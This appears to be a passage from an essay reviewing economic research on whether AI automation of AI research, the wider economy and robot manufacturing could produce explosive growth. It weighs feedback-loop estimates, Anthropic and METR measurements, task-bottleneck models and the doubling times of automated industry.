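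The software estimate needs two adjustments, one that raises r and one that lowers it. Most of the data measure only how much less computing a program needs to do the same job, so counting improvements that let it do new jobs raises r. But part of the progress came from researchers having far more computing power for experiments each year, and attributing it all to the researchers makes r too high. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects both problems, and another Forethought estimate that allows for scarce computing power gives 0.5 to 2.

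The r for hardware is less likely to be below 1, though it is also uncertain. Forethought lowers it from 5 to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to hardware research. Forethought then doubles r to 6, because better chips also help train more capable AI, and lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Chip experts think the present technology is approaching physical limits, which would reduce r further. At an r of 3, AI would have to automate 33% of hardware research for hardware alone to pass the threshold, compared with 20% at an r of 5.

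Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that progress accelerates if AI automates software research, 65% if it automates research on chip technology and 80% if it automates chip production, including building the factories. Its estimate is 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. These are rough judgements that don't account for regulation or a decision to slow down. All three kinds of automation could also fail to accelerate progress for the same reason, for example if solving problems in most fields already depends more on slow experiments than on clever researchers.

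### Experiments, waiting and coordination

The historical estimates of β come from a period when computing power and the number of researchers grew together. If AI made researchers abundant, their number could grow much faster than the supply of chips for their experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and almost all the rest for experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power.

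Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers two main obstacles to rapid progress on fixed hardware. Experiments need computing power, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that experiments and training need, so the same chips could run more of them in less time. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

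Experiments that need less computing power may not help if small experiments are a poor guide to what works in large models. There is evidence that much of the recent progress in algorithms came from improvements that work best in very large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. But it's possible that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected more chips every year, and would find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

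Even with unlimited chips, the need to do some work in sequence would limit the pace of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

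Research on AI has the same problem. Each step of a training run must wait for the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. He regards this as a large one-time gain, after which the methods for working in parallel would have to keep improving. The result depends on how fast they improve:

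- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The standard models leave this out by assuming that each doubling of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. His argument weakens the case for any particular timeline, including the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, because hardly anyone has measured how well research can run in parallel. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem for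 a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

Ord's generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, also limits how fast AI can improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a separate model in which each development cycle multiplies a gain by a number R. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers and chips are available. R also falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find, so self-amplification can end without anybody intervening.

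Progress could stop earlier if AI improved only some parts of the process. Suppose a model's training has two stages that each use half of the computing power. If AI improved one stage until it needed almost no computing power but could not improve the other, the total would fall by almost half and then stop falling. We should expect such bursts of progress because AI is better at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly. Making existing code run faster is one such task, while judging a new design for a large model requires a long and expensive test.

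### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors try to measure how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress without more human researchers or computing power. This condition is harder to meet than that of Davidson and colleagues, which also counts the chips that a growing economy could buy. Cunningham and his co-authors leave this economic feedback out of their calculation because it works more slowly.

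The loop has three links, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if their product is above 1:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
2. How much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
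3. How much each extra point raises research effort. This is the least certain link.

Since the first link is 1, the loop sustains itself only if the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency also double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point. The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI, but by April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the condition isn't met.

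On these figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop below the threshold can therefore more than double the effect of each discovery, but it still needs a continuing supply of people or chips to keep progress from slowing.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. It also refers to tasks people do, whereas much of AI research consists of experiments that use computing power. If the true gain in research effort were only twofold, the figure would be about 4% per point.

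The loop could also be stronger than this estimate suggests. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones. If half of the fourfold gain came with the last four points, the current figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, a sign that it finds the newer systems much more useful.

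The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The estimate of a threefold improvement each year dates from 2024, and Anson Ho later estimated a tenfold improvement. If research effort has only tripled each year, the first link would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. An actual gain of 9% per point would then exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again.

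I would therefore treat their conclusion that the loop is below the threshold as provisional, since it is uncertain enough that it could be wrong. They have better grounds for saying that the loop is getting stronger, because several kinds of evidence support this.

A calculation for a single company could also miss improvements that spread between companies. In Burtsev's model, a company is below the threshold if each improvement leads to further improvements 60% as large within that company. If there are two such companies, and each improvement at one also leads to improvements 50% as large at the other, their combined return is 110%, which is above the threshold.

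### What Anthropic's measurements show

AI companies publish little about how they do their research, but Anthropic has released several measures of how much of its work AI does. The best known is the share of code that Claude writes, which The Next Web covers in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though more lines of code are not the same as more discoveries.

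The increase in code has made human review the bottleneck. The Next Web calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest remaining step limits the speed of a whole process. If review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce a piece of software, the process can become at most five times as fast, even if coding is instant. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic have worked more total hours than its human staff since March 2026, but that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human instructions or approval. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

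AI's research judgement has improved more slowly than its coding. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. The Claude models of 2025 did better than the person about half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

By September 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1% in February. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17% threshold from Davidson and colleagues, which applies if AI automates software and hardware research together, because Anthropic mainly develops software. Even if the 26% counted as full automation and every other laboratory matched it, it would contribute only 0.26 to the sum, and AI would still have to automate about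 15% of hardware research to bring the total to 1. People also supervise the work that Claude leads, and the 26% figure relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

Better estimates of these shares would require an agreed list of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, is a first attempt that lists more than 60 tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. For other kinds of research, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. Such records show where scientists use AI, but a scientist who asks for help with a task may still do most of it.

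The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave it access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff between August and October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though this share is very uncertain.

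Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR's central figures are consistent with that. They attribute 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI, which means AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the top of METR's range, AI would have more than doubled the pace.

METR also gives reasons why the acceleration may be smaller than it looks. The index it used, which Anthropic compiles, measures tasks with easily checked results, on which AI tends to improve fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't easily judge these points, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating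 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Overall progress changed much less, which suggests that such impressions are a poor guide to the strength of the feedback loop. This also adds to the doubts about the fourfold gain in the calculation by Cunningham and his co-authors.

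A near-doubling is also about what their model would allow with a loop below the threshold, so METR's result does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. Burtsev points out that a process can be fast without amplifying itself, or amplify itself too slowly for anyone to notice at first. Distinguishing speed from self-amplification would require measuring how much each new model adds to research on the next. METR found that researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant, and that it can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also found signs that fully autonomous work may soon matter more, which could speed up progress further.

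Faster progress inside a laboratory would not necessarily carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broader ones that raise economic output, and they think progress in the narrow ones is more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI might then improve much faster at mathematics and programming than at work that is hard to check or that requires experience of the physical world.

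## Models in which scarce tasks hold growth back

If AI becomes very good at programming but stays poor at nursing, the size of the economy depends on how much people need nurses. Tasks can be complements, as machines and workers can. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no nurses would treat hardly anyone. Economists who doubt that AI will make growth explosive rely mostly on this point, and they call the tasks that stay scarce "bottlenecks" or "weak links".

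### Unlimited output in nine tasks out of ten

Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks, where x1 to x10 are the amounts of each task that get done. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output is:

Y = 10 / (1/x1 + 1/x2 + … + 1/x10)

With every task at 1, output is 1. If machines then do unlimited amounts of the first nine tasks, which were worth 90% of the economy, those nine fractions shrink to zero, leaving 1/x10. Output rises only tenfold, to 10.

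The people who used to do those nine tasks can then move to the tenth. With ten times as many workers on that task, x10 rises to 10 and output rises to 100. The table shows the intermediate stages, as machines make workers in the nine tasks more productive.

| Productivity in the nine tasks | Output if workers stay in their jobs | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
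| 100 | 9.2 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

The middle column is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole economy. More generally, if machines do unlimited amounts of a share s of all tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by these factors:

workers stay: (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

workers move: (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

When s is 90%, an elasticity of 0.3 gives increases of 2.7-fold and 27-fold, while an elasticity of 0.75 gives increases of 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. At an elasticity of 1 or more, the increase has no limit.

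All of these are level effects. Once the workers have moved, output per person grows only as fast as people get better at the tenth task. But the formulas limit only how far output can rise, not how quickly, so a hundredfold rise could still allow almost 18 years of growth at 30% a year.

### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what he called cost disease. When an industry improves quickly, its products become cheap and its share of spending shrinks, so industries that improve slowly make up more and more of the economy. In the ten-task example, the nine tasks start with 90% of all spending. If workers in them become 100 times as productive and nobody changes jobs, their share falls to 8%.

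Farming is the classic case. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones describes a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Such machines now add little to GDP growth, because farming's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent. People spend more of their money on things that have improved slowly, such as electricity, travel across town, window repairs and treatment for broken limbs.

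Computing seems to have followed the same course. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. With an elasticity below one, the share should fall as computing power grows.

By contrast, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing more than doubled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the cost of a given amount of AI output fell sharply. This may just be the early growth of a new product, as with computers in the 1990s. If spending kept growing this way for many years, it would be evidence that AI replaces other inputs more easily than earlier computers did.

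### Automating goods and automating research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) combines cost disease with automation. In its model, people make some goods, machines make the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between goods is below one. Each time machines take over the production of another good, more income goes to the machines' owners. But as machines multiply, the goods they make get cheaper, and spending shifts back towards goods that people make.

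In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human-made goods every year. The share of goods that machines make approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a constant rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. This could explain why American growth stayed steady through 150 years of automation. But the result depends on the pace of automation, which Aghion and colleagues chose themselves. If machines also keep getting better at the work they already do, growth or capital's share of income will usually rise.

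They then applied the same reasoning to research. If AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and ideas get harder to find, human researchers eventually limit progress, and automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If AI keeps taking over more tasks, long-run growth is higher because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

If the elasticity is below one, output can become infinite at a finite date only if AI takes over every research task, whereas at an elasticity of exactly one, a large enough share of those tasks is sufficient. The low thresholds that Davidson and colleagues found, such as 13% of all tasks, depend on an elasticity of one, because their condition treats AI's contribution to each activity as fixed however abundant AI becomes.

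Benjamin Jones doubts that automating every task would be enough. Self-driving cars can replace every driver, but adding more of them won't get anybody across town faster and might add to the traffic. Large gains would require inventing a new way to travel. Invention often requires experiments, because many theories can fit the same facts and only new facts can rule some out. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theory of physics, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

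Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The ten-task formula shows why productivity alone is a poor guide to that effect. If researchers stay in their roles, AI that is infinitely fast at half of a field's tasks doubles research output, and so does AI that is twice as fast as people at every task.

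### American automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how important weak links have been. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. Productivity growth is then:

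improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In American private business, total factor productivity grew about 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, which is roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

To estimate this lead, they needed to know when machines took over each task, which official statistics don't record. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could in principle do. The tool also estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human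 tasks each year.

They also had to assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at tasks people find easy, such as walking.

Next, they calculated that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, but cost disease would have cut capital's share of income almost to zero, so further improvements in machines would hardly have raised productivity. Inventors would probably have changed direction if firms had stopped automating, so the figure describes how growth happened and cannot show what growth would have been without further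 automation.

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research improves the machines. They ran the model with two sets of parameter values.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

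In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but only if machines can eventually do every essential task.

In the slow simulation, long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can, growth eventually explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of growth data could not show which one the economy was on.

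The difference between the two simulations comes mainly from the rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback loop in a number Φ. If the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Approximately:

Φ = (people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of total output

For private business, this is (0.5% + 1.7% / 0.7) / 3%, or just under 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, it is about 2.

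The private-business figure is so close to 1 that a small error in the automation rate could move it to the other side, so the model cannot show whether growth would eventually explode. Crossing 1 would make little difference this century, because growth accelerates slowly on either side.

The automation rate is also the least reliable number in the study. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to see how much ChatGPT's answers vary. If the true rate were half as high, the machines' estimated minimum lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the 87% result would no longer follow.

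The 87% is provisional, partly because it also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. The figure falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5. A figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Their January slides used 0.5 as the main value, and the January draft concluded that essentially all productivity growth would have vanished without further automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

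The forecast from the slow simulation has changed less. The gain in income by 2060 was 19% in the January draft, 13% in the March version and 15% in slides that Charles Jones presented in May. This consistency makes the forecast a reasonable estimate of the gain if AI resembles past automation.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run American rate, but no such speed-up has happened. If the economy began today to behave like the computer industry, it would reach each stage later than the simulation shows.

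### Acemoglu's estimate and the GATE model

According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all economically useful tasks (Potlogea and Ho, *AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025).

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates that within ten years AI will profitably take over or assist just under 5% of tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. He multiplies these figures to get a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

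GATE's elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's. The table shows how much each assumption matters, using the production formula from the ten-task example with workers free to move.

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Fall in their cost | Rise in output, elasticity 0.3 | Rise in output, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 14% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | Almost 100% | 8% | 14% |
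| 30% | Almost 100% | 66% | 144% |

The first row is close to Acemoglu's case, and the elasticity makes no visible difference there. It matters only when AI makes tasks very cheap, so most of the gap comes from how much AI can do and how cheaply. Even the largest gain in the table equals only about five years of growth at 20%, so growth in GATE stays that high only while AI keeps taking over more tasks.

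The time horizon accounts for much of this difference. Acemoglu looked ten years ahead and based his estimate on AI with roughly the abilities it had in 2023. GATE simulates the economy until full automation, and its investors pay to get there quickly. In the model, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. With its default settings, the model projects 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

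The model was also run with three changes meant to slow growth: developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and workers who lost their tasks could not move to others. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

GATE leaves out the robots that physical work requires and the time firms take to adopt new technology, so it probably overstates how quickly automation would happen. It also leaves out general technical progress and the possibility that AI improves its own software very rapidly, both of which could make growth faster.

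Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. GATE gives reason to expect growth to speed up once AI can do a large share of all work, since this happens under a wide range of assumptions. It gives much less reason to expect AI to reach that point soon. Acemoglu's estimate may be right for the decade it covers and still be of little use for predicting growth in the next.

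### Replies to the bottleneck argument

The simplest reply is that people can move to the tasks that remain scarce. In the ten-task economy, this multiplies output by a further ten, so calculations that ignore it can look too pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti find that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth, but their calculation leaves the former office workers idle. However, their long-run simulations already let workers move freely and still show slow growth.

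People might also get better at the scarce tasks. In his answer to Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggests that AI could guide workers through practical jobs in real time, as an expert looking over their shoulder would. Once machines do unlimited amounts of the other nine tasks, doubling people's output in the tenth doubles total output. But this is also a level effect, unless the guidance keeps improving.

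Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to a talk by Charles Jones, raises a more serious challenge, about speed. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, because machines, unlike people, can multiply to relieve a shortage of their work. The post predicts that robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040.

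In Jones and Tonetti's own model, if capital's share of income stays steady, growth in output per person roughly equals the rate of people's own improvement plus the automation rate divided by 1−σ. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. At that pace, the 19% of tasks that people still did in 2023 would shrink to under 1% in about 17 years. Explosive growth is therefore possible even when tasks are strongly complementary, but only if automation speeds up enormously and reaches nearly every kind of work.

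The evidence for such a speed-up is uneven. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the American military in 2005. He also notes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only one part of their job. Both examples predate today's general-purpose systems, so they are weaker guides to the future, but they show how long the last part of a job can take to automate.

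The remaining reply is that economists estimated these elasticities from past technology. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values of about 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be no higher. Those studies measure how firms responded to changes in wages or machine prices when no machine could do most human work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that research in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all machines alike, whereas real companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. He suggests including digital workers, whose number could grow with investment, and letting AI change how quickly research produces ideas. He concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that contains them.

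Digital workers would help only with tasks that software can do. The other tasks would require physical machines, and even an 18% automation rate would achieve little if factories could not produce those machines fast enough.

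## Engineering estimates of how fast automated industry could copy itself

Automated factories would need steel, electricity, chips and buildings as well as robots, so they could multiply only as fast as their whole supply chain. China's boom is an imperfect guide to that speed because an industry that mainly builds more industry needs far less housing and far fewer roads. Researchers have tried to estimate how long the necessary part of the economy would take to double if machines did all the work. With today's technology, most estimates fall between six months and three years, depending mainly on how hard factories run and how much people consume.

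### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin before robots can replace manual workers. AI systems that had mastered office work would direct people in physical jobs, watching them through phone cameras and advising each one. The estimate for this stage multiplies three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
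- Firms become about three times as productive through better planning, since the top firms are about that far ahead of the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles as office workers switch jobs.

Together these gains give roughly a tenfold rise in physical output, which Davidson and Hadshar think could take only a few years. That is too optimistic if the number of machines stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between machines and workers, four times as much effective labour only doubles output. The threefold gain from better planning would then bring the total to sixfold. The total would be lower if the gains overlap because top firms already employ many of the best workers. In either case, the gain would be a one-time increase in output rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

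Lasting growth would have to come from robots that build robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast it could double with today's hardware if AI controlled robots as well as people control their own bodies. Their preferred method compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. American manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they could reproduce their capital in about two years. Roughly half of that value goes to labour, but automated factories could run day and night, and AI direction might make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

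The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers would do six times as much work, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of existing factories, and a fast-growing industry would have to build new ones. If manufacturers normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, an industry that doubles its robot population every year has to recover that cost in one year, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost ten times as large. Building factories in a rush also adds to the cost. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper design and management shorten it again to about one year.

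The two methods agree only after large adjustments, some of which are guesses, and Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note.

Davidson and Hadshar then use learning curves, which show how costs fall as an industry gains experience. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In the chemical, energy and hardware industries, costs halved after one to ten doublings of production. The pair expect the cost of robots to halve after one to five. If it takes three, and the robot population starts by doubling every year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so the growth is hyperbolic.

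This step is weaker than the estimate of the starting speed, because a factory that costs half as much does not necessarily take half as long to build. Also, two of the cited figures, for the whole economy and for computer chips, are estimates of β by Bloom and his co-authors rather than learning curves. These estimates relate progress to research effort, so they apply here only if research grows in step with the number of robots.

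The last stage is nanotechnology, in which molecular-scale machines build other things. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this atomically precise manufacturing. Small things can usually copy themselves faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots. The comparison shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but rats and flies eat food made by other organisms, while an industrial economy has to start from ore and sunlight.

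### The Von Neumann growth rate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces these rough figures with official data on American industry. It calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate for any number of industries, but two are enough to show the idea.

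A hypothetical economy makes only machines and steel, and its labour is free. To make $100 of machines a year, machine builders need $100 of machines in their workshops and $25 of steel. Steelmakers need $50 of machines to make that much steel. So $150 of machines produces $100 of new machines a year, which is 67% of the stock. If 10% wear out each year, the stock grows by 57%, and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years.

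This rate requires the right mix of industries. If half the machines, instead of a third, were in steelworks, the workshops would have only $75 of machines and could make only $75 of new ones. The steelworks would produce more steel than anyone could use, and growth would fall to 40%. An economy with the wrong mix must rebalance before it reaches its fastest rate.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes:

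x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the output that industries use up in making other goods, such as the steel that goes into cars. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and gBx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the rate g. The Von Neumann rate is the value of g at which these three uses add up to everything the economy makes.

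The figures for A come from input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and adds two more for robots and data centres. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the tables work for an economy much like the one they describe, but weaker evidence that they work for one that devotes 16 times as large a share of output to machinery.

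Statisticians report capital stocks for only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each detailed industry the average ratio of capital to output for its group. Machine-tool makers, for example, get the same ratio as other machinery makers. This averaging matters because the result depends heavily on how much capital the machine-making industries need.

### What robots and computers add

Labour would still cost money in an automated economy, because the robots and chips have to be made. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, about the price of a car, and replaces four full-time workers because it hardly ever stops. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

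For computing, he uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can perform about 30 times as many. A server can run all year, while people work only about 2,000 hours, so one server could replace about 130 people. It costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

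The table adds these costs and three others one at a time. Growth rates are continuous, with doubling times in brackets. "Emergency use" means plants run day and night with pauses for maintenance, as in wartime, and "non-stop use" means they never pause.

| Costs included | Plants used as today | Emergency use | Non-stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 61% (1.1 years) | 85% (0.8 years) | 138% (0.5 years) |
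| Robots and computing | 56% (1.2 years) | 79% (0.9 years) | 126% (0.6 years) |
| Also dearer mining and fuel | 51% (1.4 years) | 70% (1 year) | 120% (0.6 years) |
| Also construction lags | 45% (1.5 years) | 59% (1.2 years) | 95% (0.7 years) |
| Also consumption | 23% (3 years) | 32% (2.2 years) | 57% (1.2 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants somewhere between emergency and non-stop use. The emergency figures for manufacturing come from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency, so those figures depend partly on managers' guesses.

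Robots and computing slow growth only slightly at these prices. Binder writes in his later essay that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not matter much, but in his own results such a rise lengthens the doubling time at emergency use from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before counting any of the other costs.

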